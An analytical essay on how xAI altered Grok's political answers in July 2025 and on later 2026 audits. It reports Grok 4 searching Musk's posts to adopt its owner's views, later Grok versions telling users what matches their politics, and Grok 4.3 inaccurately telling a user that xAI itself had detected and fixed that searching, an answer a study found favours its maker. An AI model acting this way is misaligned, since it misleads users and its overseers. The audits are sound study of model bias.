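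This is mostly persuasive, though "exact same" is too strong. The earlier attempt seems to be the February instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. The 10 July answer was about misinformation in society, and in the parts the press quoted, Grok did not accuse Musk of spreading it. The February scandal also differed in that it began when users found the instruction, which looked like censorship on Musk's behalf, and not because the instruction made Grok behave wildly.

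The video also includes the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose explaining that a developer can't just tell a model to be "a little bit edgier" and expect it to comply as intended. Roose is right about side effects, but changing one particular answer is much easier, and the Times's tests on political violence suggest that a few new lines in the system prompt can do it. Musk's promise was realistic if he only wanted a different reply to this question. The risk was that Grok's other behavior would change too, and his reply gives no sign that he had considered that.

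### Krugman and the case for correcting a lean

The economist Paul Krugman makes a broader argument in *The Road to MechaHitler*. He doesn't discuss the 10 July exchange, but his argument would apply to any attempt to move Grok to the right. He says language models don't reveal reality but usually summarize informed opinion quite well on subjects such as climate and economic policy. When he tried Google, its AI summaries gave the standard expert answers that climate change is real and that tax cuts rarely if ever pay for themselves. Krugman argues that Republicans reject expert opinion on both questions and so see an accurate summary as left-wing. In his view, moving Grok right therefore meant getting it to accept conspiracy theories, many of them antisemitic. He concludes that nobody can make an AI friendly to Trump's movement "without also making it vile and insane".

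Contempt for political correctness and antisemitic insinuation probably appear together more often than chance in the text a model learns from, so an instruction to adopt the first could bring some of the second with it. Grok's answer about Jewish executives in Hollywood, given the weekend before the posts, looks like an example. One of the three lines that xAI blamed for the posts was also about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

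But the other two lines, on matching a thread's tone and keeping people engaged, had no political slant. Krugman, who says he has no expertise in the technology, doesn't mention this. His conclusion is also too strong for the evidence from the 6 July prompt. In the Times's tests, that prompt moved Grok's answer on political violence to the right without making it vile.

Krugman's examples also have factual answers, while the question about Western civilization depends largely on values. A conservative can name low birth rates without believing a conspiracy theory, by taking a longer view and having a different idea of what is worth preserving. If chatbots favor the progressive side on questions like that, accuracy can't fully explain it.

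There is some evidence that they do. In December 2023 the researcher David Rozado gave Grok the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores people from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Grok came out left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Such a test is crude because the model has to pick from fixed answers that it might never give unprompted. But many of the items are about values rather than facts, so "reality has a liberal bias" is a poor defense of the result. Musk responded at the time that xAI would move Grok "closer to politically neutral".

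Correcting a model's political lean is a legitimate goal. Developers already shape a model's politics when they choose its training text and tell graders which answers to prefer, so leaving a lean in place is also a choice. Other companies publish the principles they use. 80,000 Hours points to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and to OpenAI's Model Spec, which has a section on seeking the truth together with the user. Published principles let outsiders check whether the developer treats left-leaning and right-leaning answers alike.

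The 10 July answer had real faults by such a standard. Grok had cited Bremmer for a threat that is not on his list, and it had given a single verdict on a question that reasonable people answer differently depending on their values. Musk mentioned neither fault. An engineer with only his two sentences to go on would have known that he disliked the answer and wanted it changed the next morning.

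## What was changed afterwards and how Grok's answers moved

xAI edited Grok's instructions at least three times in the five days after Musk's promise. Those edits are on record. Press accounts also report that Grok's answer about Western civilization changed, but the link between the edits and the new answer is an inference.

### The instructions of 11 July and the fertility answer

The Decoder reports that on 11 July 2025 xAI told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". eWeek reports that by the morning after Musk's promise, Grok was naming low fertility rates as the greatest risk. New England Public Media reports the same answer but doesn't say when Grok gave it. Both outlets were covering a September 2025 New York Times investigation, so they count as one source for the fertility answer.

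The new instructions could well have produced Grok's new answer. Grok had based its first answer on the yearly risk reports of the World Economic Forum and Eurasia Group, which are secondary sources in that they collect other people's judgments. A model that discounts such reports needs another basis for its answer. Birth statistics are an obvious choice, since they come from government records and show most Western countries well below replacement level.

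Grok's answer on the number of genders changed over the same few days, from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July, when it was calling the earlier idea "subjective fluff". The lines The Decoder quotes from the new prompt mention neither gender nor fertility, so a general instruction about whom to trust may be enough to reverse a specific answer.

But distrust of the media doesn't lead to any particular answer, and Grok could just as easily have named war, public debt or immigration. The timing is also somewhat uncertain, because eWeek is unreliable on other details of that week. It reports that a rogue employee was blamed for the "MechaHitler" posts, but xAI had blamed a code update.

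xAI kept separate prompts for different versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes Grok 4's prompt as of 11 July. That prompt still allowed well-supported "politically incorrect" claims and warned that media viewpoints were biased, although xAI had removed the permission for such claims from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts. If Grok 4 gave the 10 July answer with those lines in place, they did not stop it from relying on the World Economic Forum.

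Neither eWeek nor New England Public Media identifies who asked the question the second time, or which version of Grok answered. If the Times got the fertility answer by running the question with the 11 July prompt, the prompt is the likely cause. If a user got it from the live chatbot, the answer may have changed by chance, since Grok can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Grok may instead have looked up Musk's views.

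### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

On the night of Thursday 10 July, the day of Musk's promise, users discovered that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. Read reports that this happened when they asked direct questions with two possible answers, such as whether it supported Cuomo or Mamdani for mayor of New York. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for posts by Musk containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", and cited his stance as a source in its reasoning log. Others saw similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

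Grok 4's published prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. According to The Decoder, Willison's explanation is that the model has information that xAI made it and that Musk owns xAI, so when a user asks for its opinion, it uses the owner's opinion as a guide. Grok's response to a reworded question supports this explanation. When the question was whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and made a table of arguments for and against. The subject was the same in both versions, so the request for a personal opinion seems to have triggered the search for Musk's views.

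xAI gave much the same account on 15 July. According to its statement, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". (80,000 Hours is therefore wrong that xAI never explained this behavior.)

Grok's habit of consulting Musk's posts could have produced the fertility answer without any new instruction, because Musk has warned about birth rates on X for years. This is somewhat less likely because the user had asked what the biggest threat was, not what Grok thought it was, and the first answer seems to have drawn on institutional reports without Musk's posts. Still, a small change in wording the second time might have been enough to make Grok consult his posts.

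xAI's correction came in stages. By 13 July it had added a note to the prompt saying that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July it added an instruction, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate edit dealt with Grok's habit of giving its surname as "MechaHitler". It told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and xAI later added "even when asked".

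It is unclear what independent analysis means for a language model. If Grok sets aside the press, its owner and its own past statements, it can still use primary sources, but how it judges them comes from its training. These instructions therefore probably gave more weight to whatever leanings Grok had picked up in training, which Musk had complained about originally.

### The New York Times test

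The Times tried to measure how far the edits had moved Grok, using the same tests in which its answer on political violence reversed. The paper asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under each of xAI's dated prompts. It examined thousands of answers, so it presumably asked each question many times.

By 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage of the Times's article that FlowingData quotes. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which doesn't necessarily mean those answers had moved, but the Times says they had.

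The 11 July instructions may have made Grok defer less to sources and rely more on leanings from its training, which might be conservative on some questions and progressive on others. That would explain the mixed result better than a prompt that simply moved answers left or right. This is speculation, and the gender answer doesn't fit it well. More than half of the answers moved to the right, but another third moved to the left, so the evidence for a rightward shift is weaker than the first figure suggests. The press accounts also leave out how far the typical answer moved.

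On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder calls this a reversal, but it doesn't look likely to have moved Grok back toward the center. Grok's large rightward shift by 11 July had apparently happened without that permission, which xAI had withdrawn on 8 July. Distrust of the media may have mattered more. Nobody seems to have reported what Grok said about Western civilization after 15 July.

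The business version of Grok, which runs without these instructions, gave the Times answers similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The public version's slant therefore came largely from its instructions. The business version is neutral only relative to those two chatbots, and eWeek notes that the Times cited studies in which both lean left.

This is good evidence about prompts because the model stays the same while the instructions change, but for the same reason it can't reveal retraining. If xAI had retrained Grok in late July to name low birth rates as the biggest threat, a reporter who then tested the May prompt would get the retrained model's answer and record it as Grok's answer from May. To detect retraining, someone would need saved answers from the old model and would have to ask the new one the same questions with the same prompt.

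*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a way to automate part of this. A program asks a model a fixed set of general political questions, converts the answers into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and averages them. It repeats this later, then shuffles the old and new answers together many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference between the averages. In a trial based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the program correctly classified 50 pairs of prompts, 37 as different and 13 as identical.

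An outsider can use the program to detect that answers have shifted, but not in which direction or why. Kröger and Barkett assume a fixed model, so the program would flag a retrained Grok just as it would a reworded prompt. It could have detected the change of 11 July only if someone had collected Grok's answers beforehand.

### Musk on prompts and retraining

Musk spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but soon lost faith in that approach. "It is surprisingly hard to avoid woke libtard cuck and mechahitler," he wrote, in a post quoted by Private Eye's *Blaming his tool*. 80,000 Hours places the post a few hours after xAI switched the bot on X back on, which would make it about 12 July. Musk now hoped to solve the problem with a new foundation model trained on more selective data.

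Musk was right at least that fixing Grok through its prompt was hard. Private Eye reports that 36 hours after xAI had adjusted Grok to stop the antisemitism, Grok 4 was still giving its surname as "Hitler" and offering opinions on which were the "good races". It also wrote code that rated people by the supposed average IQ of their race and gender. xAI still edited the prompt again on 13 and 15 July, after Musk had declared the approach too hard. It had little choice in the short run, since a new foundation model takes months.

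The American Prospect (2025) reported on 17 July that experts thought Musk was almost certainly changing the prompt, fine-tuning Grok with human feedback, or both. That was a reasonable guess from Grok's behavior, but only the prompt changes are documented. The closest thing to a record of retraining is xAI's note about a fix to the underlying model, which concerned Grok's searches for Musk's opinions. No source found so far shows that xAI retrained Grok because of the 10 July answer alone.

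It is also unclear what happened to the promised foundation model. xAI has trained others since. In an undated post, Musk announced that one called V9-Medium had finished training, with "a lot of Cursor data" added in a supplementary stage. Cursor makes a code editor, so its data would presumably make Grok better at programming. The post does not show whether xAI ever filtered the rest of the training text for politics, as Musk had said it would.

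Meanwhile, Grok's answers continued to contradict Musk. In August 2025, after X briefly suspended Grok's account, its replies to users attributed the suspension to its having accused Israel and the United States of committing genocide in Gaza. Musk replied, perhaps correctly, that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason. A month later Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that "every day you see Grok completions that are critical of Elon and his positions". By November, however, users were sharing Grok answers that ranked Musk as the world's top human.

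### Audits in 2026

Examples like these are easy to find on either side. Several 2026 studies are more systematic, and one compares an older version of Grok with a newer one.

In Joan Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted users reveal their politics in conversation, ask "So should abortion be legal?" and then press twice for a direct answer. A language model scores each answer that takes a position, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda ran the script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July, with fifty conversations for each political identity.

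Grok 3 gave both liberal and conservative users answers that roughly matched their views. When it took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones, where higher scores are more liberal. Grok 4.3 no longer did this for liberals. Its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the user had pressed it. Strong conservatives still got answers close to their own view, at 0.83.

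An ordinary bias score would not have shown most of this, because both versions usually declined to take a side. If each refusal counts as a 5, the overall averages are 5.10 and 4.72. Because of the refusals, the more striking numbers are also based on few answers. Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice.

Timoneda also tested whether Grok carried its impression of a user over to another subject. After the abortion questions, the scripted user asked for the first time whether people should have free access to guns. Of the six companies' systems in the study, only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's views on abortion. This part of the study covered no version of Grok except 4.3, so it can't show whether the tendency is new. Grok 4.3 was also the most accommodating of the six on climate change. It stated the scientific consensus firmly to a user who had revealed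 nothing, but sided outright with climate skeptics in about a quarter of its answers to them.

The abortion result is the best evidence that more than the public prompt has changed. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, before the July dispute, and Grok 4.3 in April 2026. Timoneda seems to have queried both through the developer interface, where the chatbot's public instructions don't normally apply, so the difference probably lies in the models. Abortion is also a social issue, the area where the Times had found Grok moving left under xAI's prompts. But xAI released several models in between, and Timoneda cautions that outsiders can't tell whether the company intended the change or whether it was a side effect of other training decisions.

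*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) measured whether AI models favor the companies that made them, which is a separate question from political lean. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different requests for comment. Other models graded how favorable each response was. Finke and Casper adjusted for how favorable each model was in general and how negative each story was, then measured how much more favorable each company's models were toward their own maker. On a scale where 0 means no favoritism and 1 means total favoritism, xAI's models scored 0.148, the highest of the seven companies, followed by DeepSeek at 0.082, Anthropic at 0.047 and OpenAI at 0.036. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favoritism.

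One of the stories was about Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions. Grok 4.3 was asked how a user should treat xAI in light of it, and answered that no changes were needed because the searching was "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed. In fact, users had detected it. Finke and Casper picked this response as an extreme case. They also found that the newest models were the least partial at each of the four companies whose models showed favoritism, though newer models may be better at noticing a test. Their experiment doesn't reveal the cause of the favoritism. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or the bias might come from internal documents in the training data that favor the company.

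xAI's model has also written an encyclopedia. The company launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, and it is the closest thing xAI has published to the rewritten body of knowledge that Musk promised in June. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. They used a program that estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the author supports conservatives or liberals. Where Wikipedia reports that the Republican governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion law, Grokipedia introduces him in the same sentence as "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

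In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democrats the figure was 53%, and the average lean was almost the same on both sites. Koch and Posztos attribute the gap to the politicians' ideology, measured by their votes in Congress. A biography's apparent conservatism rises with the politician's, about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies seem to read somewhat as if each politician's supporters had written them.

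"Stretches" is slightly generous, because the biographies also shift to the right overall. On their fitted line, a politician at the exact center of the scale gets a more conservative biography than on Wikipedia, and only those well to the left of center get a more liberal one. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, a separate audit by Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), likewise found Grokipedia favorable toward most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and less so toward social liberals.

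Koch and Posztos also looked for Musk's personal influence. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. The Musk-backed group's biographies had shifted right by 0.172 and the others' by 0.156, a difference well within the range of chance. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a small effect, but it rules out a large one.
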